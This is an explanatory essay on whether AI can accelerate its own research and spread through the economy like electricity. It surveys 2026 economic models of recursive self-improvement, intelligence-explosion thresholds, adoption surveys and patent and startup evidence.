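A defender of acceleration can accept that ideas get harder to find. *Where I have landed on “ideas getting harder to find”, in a nutshell*, a forum post, argues that people also get better at finding them, and that growth depends on the balance between the two. On this view, the slowdown of the past fifty years is an aberration in a long history of acceleration.

That may be right about the past, but part of the reason people got better at finding ideas is that there were more people looking. For growth to stay constant, research effort has to rise as fast as research productivity falls, which means that

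long-run growth rate = growth rate of research effort/β

American research effort grew about 4.3 percent a year from the 1930s, which with a β of 3.4 gives productivity growth of about 1.3 percent. Effort cannot keep rising at that rate if people have to supply it. If 1 worker in 100 does research today and the workforce grows 1 percent a year, every worker would have to be a researcher in about 140 years at that rate. If research effort grew only 1 percent a year, in line with the population, productivity growth would settle at about 0.3 percent. This is a strong argument against lasting acceleration as long as the amount of research depends on the number of people.

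It is much weaker if machines can do the research, because better machines would then add to the research effort. Growth would speed up if each 1 percent improvement in AI increased that effort by more than β percent, where β is about 0.2 if improving AI is like improving chips and 3.4 if it is like raising productivity across the whole economy.

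## Whether AI speeds up the making of better AI

Washing machines did not help engineers build better dynamos, but AI researchers already use AI to write code and plan experiments. How much this matters depends on how research effort turns into progress. Economists often describe this with the equation

dA/dt = cA^p R^q

where A is the quality of the technology, R is research effort and c is a constant. The exponent p shows whether past progress makes the next improvement easier or harder. The exponent q is 1 if twice as many researchers get twice as much done, and lower if they get in one another's way.

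Now suppose AI supplies the effort. If a better algorithm lets an AI researcher run on half as many chips, its owner can run twice as many copies. R is then proportional to A, and the feedback exponent rises from p to p + q. Without more people or chips, progress can keep speeding up only if p + q is above 1.

Suppose A takes a year to double the first time. If p is 0.5 and q is 0.8, their sum is 1.3. The second doubling then takes about ten months, the tenth takes less than two, and the formula has A reaching infinity after a little over five years. If p is 0.1 and q is 0.6, the sum is 0.7. The second doubling then takes about fifteen months and the tenth takes six and a half years, even though 512 times as many machine researchers are at work by then. The added researchers still help a great deal, because with a fixed research staff the tenth doubling would take about 270 years.

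The estimates by Bloom and colleagues, who assume that q is 1, put the sum above the threshold for chips (about 1.8) but below it for the whole economy (less than −1). Machine researchers could therefore set off a runaway only if improving AI is more like improving chips than like improving the whole economy.

One can check which side AI is on without knowing p or q separately. If a technology improves at a steady percentage rate while research effort grows, the added effort must just offset the added difficulty, so

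(1 − p) × growth rate of A = q × growth rate of R

The return to research, which is the growth rate of A divided by that of R, therefore equals q/(1 − p). If p is below 1, this return is above 1 exactly when p + q is above 1. Epoch AI's *Parallelization Constraints Could Delay a Technological Singularity* describes this as the conventional way to judge whether the feedback would explode.

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* applies the test to AI software and finds that the software has probably improved faster than the number of researchers has grown. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, get a less favourable ratio of about 1. They measure software by algorithmic efficiency, which they take to triple each year, so that developers need only a third of the computing to train an equally good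 model. They count both people and chips as research effort, and assume that effort also triples each year, because staff at leading laboratories has grown two- to threefold a year and the supply of AI chips about 3.3-fold. If effort had only doubled each year, the ratio would be ln 3/ln 2, or about 1.6.

The answer therefore depends partly on how much of researchers' past progress came from their chips. The test also assumes that a huge machine workforce would behave like a growing human one. But a million copies of an AI might run out of work in an afternoon and have to wait for the next experiment to end.

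### Tasks that stay slow

Aghion, Jones and Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, treat research as a collection of tasks and assume that doing more of one cannot easily make up for doing less of another, so the slowest tasks limit the overall pace. Suppose an AI project takes ten weeks, six for writing code and four for running experiments. If AI writes the code ten times as fast, the project takes 4.6 weeks. Even if AI writes it instantly, the project still takes four weeks, so faster coding alone can speed up the project by at most 2.5 times.

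In their model, if machines take over some research tasks and then stop, growth speeds up temporarily and then returns to its earlier long-run rate. If machines keep taking over more tasks, growth settles at a higher rate because people can concentrate on the tasks that remain. Suppose 1,000 researchers are split evenly across 100 tasks, with ten people on each. Once machines do 50 of the tasks, each remaining task has 20 people, and once machines do 90, each has 100. If machines take over half the remaining tasks every five years, the number of people per task grows about 15 percent a year with no new hires.

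That is faster growth but not a runaway, which in this model requires machines to do every task. Aghion and colleagues also work out a case in which people and machines can stand in for each other more easily. There, a runaway can begin while people still do some of the research. (The published proof contained a mistake, which the economist Phil Trammell corrected.)

Even complete automation might not be enough. Inventors now spend longer learning what others have discovered, and an AI that can absorb far more than a person might escape that problem. But if people have already made the easy discoveries, only harder ones remain for an AI. Aghion and colleagues compare this to improving the fishermen without changing "what is in the pond". Physical limits would also remain. Since the Second World War, computers have become about 10^11 times faster, but power stations have become only modestly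 more efficient and are close to thermodynamic limits.

Running experiments is the obvious slow task in AI research. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that 90 percent of the computing OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went into experiments, and only 10 percent into final training runs. An AI with good judgement might need fewer experiments. Economists have tried to measure how easily laboratories can replace computing with researchers from changes in their relative cost, but the results were inconclusive.

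Some ideas may also work only at large scale, in which case AI researchers could invent excellent algorithms but have to wait for enough chips to use them. Another study that Cunningham and colleagues cite found that algorithmic efficiency had improved about 2.5-fold a year for the largest models but only 1.5-fold for small ones. However, people may have found algorithms suited to large models because they kept building larger models, and might have found different ones if chips had been scarce.

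AI could also help with the supply of chips. Forethought's *Once AI Research Is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* considers three feedback loops, in which AI improves software, improves chip technology or increases chip production. The paper estimates that the software loop has about a 50 percent chance of sustaining acceleration by itself, compared with about 65 percent for chip technology and 80 percent for chip production. These estimates are subjective. Chip production has the highest odds but is probably the slowest loop, because companies need years to build factories and power supplies. Local opposition can also block construction. It led American developers to cancel at least 20 data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026, according to figures from *The Economist* that Cunningham and colleagues quote.

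### Three models from 2026

Cunningham and colleagues ask whether AI could keep speeding up its own progress if laboratories stopped adding staff and chips. They call this self-sustaining acceleration, and they find that it requires

return to research × response of research effort to AI capability × response of AI capability to algorithmic efficiency > 1

Cunningham and colleagues put the first term at 1, as above. For the third they use the Epoch Capabilities Index, in which the research institute Epoch AI combines results from many tests of AI models. The index rises about 4.5 points when developers double the computing used to train a model, or 6.5 points when they multiply it by e, about 2.7. They assume that better algorithms have the same effect as more computing, so the third term is 6.5. The second term must then be above 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means that each extra point on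 the index must raise the productivity of AI research by more than about 15 percent.

Their estimate of the actual figure is 9 percent per point. Claude Opus 4.8, a model from the AI company Anthropic, scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 together with its programming tool Claude Code. At the time, there was no clear evidence that AI made engineers more productive. In a survey that Anthropic published in April 2026, its engineers reported that AI made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 percent per point, compounded. Reaching the threshold would have required a nearly twelvefold gain.

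Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the feedback loops are "not currently strong enough" to sustain acceleration but seem to be getting stronger. They also think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. Technical workers surveyed by METR, the research organisation where Cunningham works, reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. A twofold gain would be only about 4 percent a point. Both figures are self-reported, and people are poor judges of how much faster a tool makes them.

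The threshold is just as uncertain, because estimates of algorithmic progress differ so much. The table repeats the calculation with several estimates that Cunningham and colleagues list, still assuming that research effort triples each year.

| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | Return to research | Gain in research productivity needed per index point |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 0.8 | 18% |
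| 3-fold | 1.0 | 15% |
| 3.5-fold | 1.1 | 13% |
| 10-fold | 2.1 | 7% |

The tenfold estimate covers the whole process of making a model, not just the first stage of training. If it is right and engineers are four times as productive, the loop is already strong enough. If they are only twice as productive, it falls short in every row.

An average over 16 points can also hide a recent change. Suppose engineers' productivity doubled over the first 12 points and doubled again over the last four. The average gain would still be 9 percent a point, but the gain over the last four would be about 19 percent a point, which is above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues expect the effect to grow as models improve, since GPT-5 clearly helped researchers more than GPT-2 did.

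Using AI to improve AI can speed up progress even if the feedback is too weak to keep progress accelerating. As with a core technology and its users, feedback half as strong as sustained acceleration requires would eventually double the pace of algorithmic progress that people and chips could achieve alone. The pace would then stay at that level.

Even a loop above the threshold may speed up progress only temporarily. Suppose training a model requires two processes that cost $50 million each, and AI can improve only one. Making that process 100 times cheaper lowers the total from $100 million to $50.5 million, and further improvements can save at most another $0.5 million. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most with tasks whose results are easy to check, such as making code run faster. It might help much less with designing a new kind of model. AI could also become much better at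 improving its own test scores without becoming equally good at other work, which would be progress in AI research but not necessarily towards strong AI.

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, reaches a similar threshold by treating AI progress a little like an epidemic. His reproduction number is

(gain in research productivity from better AI × share of the gain that survives) / rate at which research gets harder

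Better AI can help people build the next generation of models, but some of the gain is lost if, for example, people take months to check the AI's suggestions or cannot find chips to test them. If the ratio of each improvement to the previous one is above 1, improvements grow from one generation to the next, while if it is below 1, the effects die away.

Burtsev has no measurements of these quantities, so his scenarios show only what different values would imply. He sets the scenario without feedback so that strong AI arrives in about 2050, broadly in line with surveys of experts. He places strong AI halfway to the limit of what current methods can achieve, and superintelligence, which is AI well beyond strong AI, four-fifths of the way. The peak reproduction numbers below follow from his formula.

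| Assumed strength of feedback | Peak reproduction number | Years until strong AI | Further years until superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 24 | 72 |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 21.4 | 52.8 |
| 3 | 1.06 | 12.9 | 11.8 |
| 6 | 2.1 | 8.4 | 2.7 |
| 15 | 5.3 | 4.5 | 0.5 |

In the second row, the reproduction number never comes near 1, yet feedback still brings strong AI more than two and a half years sooner. Feedback saves eleven years in the third row, but the number rises barely above 1 and falls back below it before strong AI arrives. A forecaster who ignores feedback could therefore be badly wrong about timing even if there is never a lasting runaway. In every row, though, feedback saves more time after strong AI arrives, the period Good and Vinge had in mind, than before.

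Laboratories also learn from one another. Suppose each improvement at either of two laboratories leads, on average, to 0.7 further improvements there and 0.4 at the other. Neither laboratory could sustain the process alone, but together they turn each improvement into 1.1 more. A laboratory that measured only the effect on its own work would miss that the process can sustain itself across both.

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models the rest of the economy as well as AI research. In the model, research in one sector makes research in others more productive, and higher output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if these technological and economic feedback loops together outweigh the growing difficulty of finding ideas, even if no single loop is strong enough. In the version that Cunningham and colleagues use,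 a software loop of strength 0.6 and economic loops of combined strength 0.5 would be enough, because their sum exceeds 1.

Davidson and colleagues also ran a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress. In it, a singularity follows within six years if machines do all software research and 5 percent of the work in other sectors. They find that bottlenecks do not prevent this if machines take over the remaining tasks quickly enough.

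This does not contradict Cunningham and colleagues, who include Davidson's co-author Basil Halperin. They ask whether AI's present help is enough, while the simulation starts after machines have taken over all software research. An AI that could do that would already be a long way towards strong AI. The six years are therefore a forecast of what might happen once such an AI exists, and don't cover the time people will take to build it.

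### Signs of a faster pace

AI progress has sped up. Epoch AI reports in *AI Capabilities Progress Has Sped Up* that the best score on its index rose about 15 points a year after April 2024, about 90 percent faster than before. Outsiders can run the tests behind the index, so it is better evidence than a laboratory's account of its own work.

But the change came too early for feedback to have caused it. It happened almost a year before Anthropic released Claude Code, and a METR study found that the AI tools of early 2025 made experienced programmers less productive. If feedback had taken over later, the index's growth should have kept accelerating as the tools improved. Instead, later figures from Epoch AI put the increase since September 2024 at about 14 points a year, so progress sped up and then continued at a steady rate.

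Spending could account for most of that speed. Since 2010, the computing used to train notable AI models has grown by a factor of four to five each year. At 6.5 points for each factor of e, this growth alone adds 9 to 10 points a year to the index. A yearly tripling of algorithmic efficiency adds another 7. The total of 16 or 17 points is slightly more than the index has risen, so feedback isn't needed to explain the rise. Laboratories also bought much of the improvement in algorithms by hiring more researchers and giving them more chips for experiments.

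This calculation is rough, partly because developers have published little about training since 2024. It also gives 16 or 17 points a year for the years before 2024, when the index rose only about half as fast. It therefore cannot explain why progress sped up, and shows only that the present pace does not require AI to be doing much of the research.

Laboratories report larger changes in how they work. Anthropic says its engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. It also compared its Claude models' research decisions with those of human researchers. Models released in 2025 did better half the time, and Claude Mythos Preview did better 64 percent of the time in April 2026. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used to run AI for coding had grown 100-fold in six months.

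None of these figures measures the speed of research. Engineers who let AI write their code may produce more lines than they need. OpenAI's figure measures how much the company spends on AI help, not the results, and a 100-fold rise could be from 0.01 percent to 1 percent. In tests of AI research skills, recent models generally beat people who have 8 to 40 hours to work on problems such as making code faster, but they often fail at complicated debugging.

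In September 2026, Anthropic estimated that Claude had led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1 percent in February. The figure is self-reported and based on ratings by Anthropic's own models. Yet a system card, or safety report, that Anthropic published the same month found no sustained doubling of the company's pace of progress due to AI.

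Those two findings are compatible. If AI did 26 percent of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, research would go only 1/0.74, or about 1.35, times as fast. To double the pace, AI would have to do half the work instantly, and people could never have to wait for experiments or check the results. But a rise from 1 percent to 26 percent in six months is very fast, and the effect on pace grows more quickly than the share.

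OpenAI said in September that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", by which it means a system that can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people still set the priorities. This claim is also self-reported, and people still had to intervene in more than half of the successful tasks that took the system four to eight hours.

The technology writer Ramez Naam argues in *Where's the "Intelligence Explosion"?* (2026) that the rate of progress has not kept climbing, and the Epoch figures support him. They are good evidence against a strong loop so far, but weaker evidence against one that has only just begun, because, as Burtsev points out, a process that has barely passed the threshold looks much like ordinary progress at first. The effects also appear only with the next model. If each improvement leads to 1.5 more and a new generation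 takes six months, the gains can grow no faster than 2.25-fold a year.

Forecasters disagree about how soon this might happen. In a METR study of August 2025, the median expert gave a 20 percent chance that growth in effective computing, which combines chips and algorithms, would triple in speed by 2029. Forecasters with strong track records gave 8 percent. In May 2026, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a 60 percent chance that an AI system could build its own successor without help by the end of 2028. Clark has seen more of the recent work, but he has a stake in the result.

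Better measurements would be fairly easy to get. Cunningham and colleagues suggest asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice as many researchers, with twice as much computing, and with both. If managers said that extra researchers would achieve little without extra chips, that would suggest that a shortage of chips would soon limit even an unlimited supply of machine researchers.

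## Whether AI is spreading and prompting inventions as electricity did

Most people who use AI use it for tasks like drafting letters, answering customers and checking contracts, rather than for building better AI. The third premise of the argument is mainly about these users. AI is a general-purpose technology only if it spreads to most sectors, keeps improving, and leads people in those sectors to invent things. Rising test scores leave little doubt that it keeps improving. It is harder to tell how widely people use it, and harder still to tell what they have invented with it.

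### Who uses AI

The US Census Bureau regularly asks employers whether they use AI. *AI and the Two Margins of Work* (Esposito and Zhang, 2026) reports that 3.7 percent were using it to produce goods or services in September 2023, and 10 percent in October 2025. The Bureau then began asking about AI use in any part of the business, and the share was 17 percent in November 2025 and 24 percent in October 2026. Joining the two series exaggerates the growth, because most of the jump from 10 to 17 percent must have come from the new wording.

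AI use is more common among workers than among firms. In a separate survey, 33 percent of employed Americans used generative AI for their jobs in mid-2024, and 45 percent did by the second quarter of 2026. Some of them use it without their firm having decided to adopt it. The Census figure also gives a shop with three employees the same weight as a bank with 100,000.

The most famous adoption figure is that ChatGPT had 100 million users about two months after its release. Epoch AI's *After the ChatGPT Moment* cites it as evidence that AI is spreading incredibly quickly, since Spotify and Netflix took far longer. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor dispute the comparison in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology. They argue that Spotify was invitation-only at first, and that social networks are of little use until one's friends have joined. They also point out that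 ChatGPT apparently took another year to reach 200 million users. But that slowdown did not last, and in October 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, put the number at 800 million a week.

Their better objection is that the number of users does not show how much people use a technology, or for what. Nearly a year after ChatGPT first offered "thinking" models, which work through a problem before answering, fewer than 1 percent of its users chose one on any given day. In a survey by the American Medical Association, most doctors said they used AI, but this included transcribing notes. About 12 percent used it for a second opinion on a diagnosis, up from 11 percent the year before.

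Even regular use of AI may not change much at work. Esposito and Zhang cite a study of Danish administrative records by Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard, who found no effect on earnings or recorded hours two years after adoption and ruled out effects larger than 2 percent. Employers may still have gained in ways that pay and hours do not reflect, such as better service.

AI use is also still concentrated in a few places and occupations. In *The Anthropic Economic Index report*, Appel, McCrory and colleagues (2025) found that 36 percent of sampled conversations with Anthropic's Claude were about computing and mathematics, and 3 percent were about business and financial work. Claude use was about 4.6 times as high as expected for the working-age population in Singapore, and a fifth as high as expected in Nigeria. Claude is unusually popular with programmers, so use of other AI products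 may be more evenly spread. But steam engines were also concentrated in 1800, when a few industries owned most of them.

Many more occupations could use AI. Esposito and Zhang cite an estimate that about 80 percent of American workers could have at least a tenth of their tasks affected by language models. This estimate is of potential use, and fuel cells also had the potential to be widely used. Judging by present use, AI is becoming pervasive but is not there yet.

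### AI and electricity at the same age

Whether this counts as fast depends on the starting date. Esposito and Zhang, who both work for micro1, a company that hires people to train AI models, date a breakthrough, a first usable product and a mass standard for each technology. For computers, they choose the microprocessor in 1971, the personal computer of 1977 and the IBM PC of 1981. For AI, they choose the image-recognition result of 2012, OpenAI's language model GPT-2 in February 2019 and ChatGPT in November 2022.

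They start their comparison at the first usable product, but the other starting points are easy to try with their dates. The table shows how long each technology took to reach about 45 percent of American workers.

| Clock starts at | Computers | Generative AI | AI faster by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakthrough | 22 years | 13.5 years | 1.6 |
| First usable product | 16 years | 7 years | 2.3 |
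| Mass standard | 12 years | 3.5 years | 3.4 |

AI is eight or nine years ahead of computers in every row, because both technologies took about six years to get from breakthrough to product and about four more to become a mass standard. But the ratio of their speeds depends heavily on the starting point. AI spread more than three times as fast as computers if the count starts with ChatGPT, but less than twice as fast if it starts in 2012.

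Esposito and Zhang count the internet's spread from 1995, when it opened to commerce, and by that measure it spread as fast as AI. In 2001, six years later, 42 percent of American workers were using it. But the Arpanet carried its first messages a quarter of a century before 1995, and the internet's spread would look very slow if they had counted from then.

The comparison with electricity depends even more on the dates chosen. Esposito and Zhang start in 1896, when a transmission line began carrying power from Niagara Falls to Buffalo, and find that motors supplied a tenth of factory power eight years later. But Edison's Pearl Street station was supplying customers in 1882, and manufacturers were probably driving machines with electricity by 1883. If Pearl Street was the first usable product, then electricity supplied 0.3 percent of factory power seven years later, and AI is far ahead of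 where electricity was at that point.

One can also date AI from the 1990s, when banks were using neural networks to read cheques, rather than from GPT-2, which could write a passable paragraph but was useful to few businesses. By that count, AI has spread about as fast as electric motors did. AI took about thirty years to reach a quarter of American firms, and electric motors took 27 years from Pearl Street to reach a quarter of factory power.

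These figures also measure different things. A firm counts as an AI user if it uses AI at all, but electricity's share of horsepower shows how much of the work motors did. The nearest equivalent for AI is its share of working time. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a World Bank conference talk with the same title as the newsletter, Narayanan noted that 40 percent of American adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of work hours. Those figures are from 2024, about five years after GPT-2. Motors already supplied just under 5 percent of factory power three years after the Niagara line.

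So by amount of use, AI in 2024 was no further along than electricity had been at a similar age, even when electricity's age is counted from a late start date. This comparison is a little unfair to AI, since it compares AI use across all American work with electricity use in factories alone, where motors were most useful. AI use has also grown since 2024. But the comparison is a useful check on user counts, which are the source of nearly every claim that AI is spreading at record speed.

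### Inventions that use AI

Robots offer one way to count downstream inventions. *The "Gold Rush" in AI and Robotics Patenting Activity* (Guidetti, Leoncini and Macaluso, 2026) uses official classifications, keywords and patent text to sort patents from 1980 to 2019 into three groups: core AI, such as machine learning methods; traditional robots; and robots with AI built into them. A welding robot that repeats a fixed path would count as a traditional robot, while one that learns to recognise the part in front of it would count as an AI robot.

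Patents for AI robots accelerated sharply from the early 2010s, while those for traditional robots grew more gradually. Guidetti and his co-authors also cite figures showing that patent applications for AI in robotics and control grew about 55 percent a year between 2013 and 2016, enough to nearly quadruple in three years.

Inventors in another field had clearly taken up AI, as electrical inventors' customers once took up the motor, but they did so before most firms were using it. As late as 2023, fewer than 4 percent of American employers used AI in production, so its spread among firms can't have caused a surge that began a decade earlier. Likewise, patents in Britain took off while steam was still rare. The argument's second premise requires the opposite order, with inventions multiplying once the technology is widespread.

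In China, patents for core AI and for AI robots moved together over the long run, but in the United States the link was weak. If AI prompted the robot inventions, we would expect a stronger link in the United States, which produced much of the leading AI research. The Chinese government promoted both fields, and universities and public bodies there took out many of the patents, so patents in both could have risen without either field causing the other's growth. The American result may partly reflect a division of labour. Guidetti and colleagues found little integration at the level of patent applicants, but a robot maker can use AI that another company developed. Most downstream electrical inventors had also worked outside the electrical industry.

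Their data end three years before ChatGPT. More recent evidence from software is less favorable. Demirer, Musolff and Yang, in research that MIT Sloan described in September 2026, found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180 percent but software releases by only 30 percent, with no matching rise in downloads. On those figures, each release took more than twice as much coding activity as before (2.8/1.3 is about 2.2).

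Some of that activity may have made the programs better. But people still have to decide what to build, test it, and persuade others to use it, and those steps seem to have sped up much less. Even so, 30 percent more releases would be a large rise in downstream invention if the typical release were as new and useful as before. Judging by the downloads, it probably is not, or at least many of the new programs compete for the same users.

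In science, too, individual output has risen more clearly than the total stock of discoveries. Hao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus*, studied about 41 million papers. Scientists who used AI published roughly three times as many papers as those who did not, but AI research covered a range of topics almost 5 percent narrower. Productive scientists may be quicker to adopt AI, so the threefold difference doesn't show how much AI would raise other scientists' output. Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that much of the gain in fields like science goes into an arms race. Scientists could all write twice as many papers to compete for the same number of jobs and grants without learning anything more.

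New firms are another rough sign of invention. Esposito and Zhang report two studies from 2026. In one, firm formation rose by more than 10 percent after ChatGPT's release in industries where AI can do more of the work of starting a business. In the other, industries more exposed to AI had about 20 percent more startups. This is stronger evidence than Jovanovic and Rousseau found for electricity, where the link between adoption and new firms was barely visible. But the new firms tend to be small, and openings in the more exposed industries have not yet added more jobs than openings elsewhere. Many of the new firms may be selling familiar services, such as bookkeeping, with fewer staff.

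It may also be too early to tell. Esposito and Zhang use a count of new job titles by the economist David Autor and colleagues to show how slowly computers created new kinds of work. Titles added during the 1980s accounted for 3.8 percent of American labour in 1990, but titles added during the 1990s accounted for 11.4 percent in 2000, more than twenty years after the first personal computers. If AI follows the same course, its new occupations will barely show up in such counts until the 2040s. Another economist, Jeffrey Lin, used different lists of job titles and found that the share fell from 8.2 percent to 4.4 percent between the same two years. Since these two careful counts of the computer era disagree even on whether the share rose or fell, a quick verdict on AI is unlikely.

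### Decades, or a few years

Narayanan and Kapoor infer from electrification that AI will take decades to transform the economy, even if it keeps improving. They divide the process by which an invention affects the economy into four stages: developers build better models, firms turn the models into products, people learn to use the products, and organisations and laws adapt to them. A better model speeds up the first stage but may do little for the last. For example, American air traffic controllers still use technology from the middle of the twentieth century, though the drawbacks of the delay are obvious.

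They also argue that earlier technologies have already sped up the steps that were easy to speed up, so AI often helps with a step that was not causing the delay. Suppose a builder takes two weeks to write a planning application and the council takes a year to decide on it. An AI that writes the application in an hour shortens the process by less than 4 percent.

Jason Crawford, who writes Roots of Progress, reaches a similar conclusion from steam engines and electric motors. Farming took thousands of years to spread and industry took centuries, so he allows for further acceleration and guesses that AI will take decades. However, some of the shortcomings he saw in 2024, such as AI's "scant ability to plan", have shrunk much faster than that. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding, whose work influenced Narayanan and Kapoor, argues that countries gained most from past general-purpose technologies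 by training large numbers of ordinary engineers to apply them, which is slow.

The slow reading's greatest strength is that it explains why many people use AI at work while its effects on pay and hours are hard to find. It would be much less plausible if established firms began to report large gains within a year or two of adopting AI, without first reorganising. Narayanan and Kapoor say that neither a disappointing model nor a breakthrough should change anyone's mind, because their claim is about how AI is used. They concede that they are more likely to be wrong if AI learns to improve itself recursively.

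The forum reply *AI is Not Normal Technology* objects that *AI as Normal Technology* infers that AI is continuous with past technologies because its effects are arriving gradually. The reply suggests that the effects may be gradual only at first. This is a fair logical point, but a slow start is not evidence of a sudden change later either.

Appel and colleagues point out that AI runs on computers and networks people already have, and that people can use it by typing or speaking, without special training. AI may therefore spread faster than electricity did. They cite a Gallup survey in which the share of American employees using AI at work rose from 20 to 40 percent in two years.

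They credit the economist Anton Korinek with a more interesting suggestion, that AI may speed up its own diffusion. It has usually taken skilled workers to find out how to use a new technology in an unfamiliar setting. A factory owner in 1900 who wanted a motor on every machine needed engineers who understood both motors and his trade, and there were few of them. If AI can study how a firm works, rewrite its software and teach its staff, it can supply some of the complements that electrification had to wait for. People do seem to be delegating more to AI, as the share of Claude conversations in which the user hands over a complete task rose from 27 to 39 percent in eight months.

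Anthropic sells Claude, but its report also contains the best objection to Korinek's suggestion. For complex work, an AI needs information scattered around the firm, and collecting it may require expensive new data systems and reorganisation. An AI also cannot read what an experienced clerk has never written down. Korinek's suggestion will look wrong if few firms report a gain after AI programs that can carry out long tasks have been cheap and common for several years.

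Payroll figures might seem to rule out a sudden transition already. In Esposito and Zhang's model, AI computing becomes 50 percent more efficient and starting a new project becomes easier. Paid hours fall by 4.6 percent if the whole efficiency gain arrives at once, but never by more than 0.23 percent if it arrives over seven years, roughly the pace they infer from adoption so far. American payrolls show no sudden fall, and industries more exposed to language models have not lost significantly more jobs than others.

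The 4.6 percent figure, however, depends on existing firms needing time to sell more of what they make. When Esposito and Zhang instead assume that firms can expand at once, even a sudden gain cuts hours by only 0.07 percent, which is too little to notice. They also acknowledge that the payroll data fit a slow spread and no effect equally well. Comparing new firms with old ones in the same industry would better distinguish these possibilities. If missing complements are holding AI back, the new firms should gain first, as firms building new factories did with electricity.

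### Where the comparison breaks down

No company had to run a new wire to each AI user. This difference from electricity matters most at home, where electrification depended on the grid. In Esposito and Zhang's timeline, 39 to 45 percent of American adults were using generative AI after five or six years, while electric service took 26 years to reach that share of households. But the internet reached that share in five years, also helped by existing wires, since most homes had a telephone line.

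The missing grid should make less difference to firms. Large factories could generate their own power from the start, but they delayed electrifying because of the cost of replacing buildings and machines that still worked. A firm adopting AI can face a similar cost in changing its procedures and records. Narayanan and Kapoor think instant access has probably made diffusion only slightly faster. They think it feels much faster because people now have to decide about each new use as soon as they hear of it, whereas in the 1990s they could put off thinking about the internet until they could afford a computer.

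A deeper difference is that AI can do some of the thinking. *Closer to Language than Steam* (Fang, Tao and Li, 2025) compares AI to the invention of writing, because it adds to what people can do with their minds rather than their muscles. The comparison is loose, and the paper never measures the quantities in its formulas, but the distinction matters for invention. Kevin Kelly's farmer had to think of the electric pump himself. An AI could suggest the pump, draw it, and look for other tools on the farm to electrify. If AI does this well, it is a method of invention as well as a component, and a forecast based on electrification would underestimate how many inventions will follow. The software figures are still a reason for some caution, because a large increase in the work AI does well led to a much smaller increase in finished products.

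Adding users also affects costs differently. Each new customer on the grid usually made electricity cheaper for the rest. A new AI user helps pay for developing the models too, but competes with other users for scarce chips and power. *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* (Wang and Chen, 2026) cites an International Energy Agency projection that data centres will use 950 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2030, up from 485 in 2025, an increase of about 14 percent a year. Power companies and chip makers need years to build new plants, so demand can grow faster than supply even if the software is ready.

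A shortage of computing would reduce the gains from AI less if suppliers responded more readily to higher prices. In Esposito and Zhang's model, the same improvement in AI raises consumption after fifteen years by 8.0 percent if the supply of computing responds strongly to prices and by 5.7 percent if it responds weakly, a loss of less than a third of the benefit. The model does not include AI research, where experiments need a great deal of computing and a shortage could reduce the gains much more.
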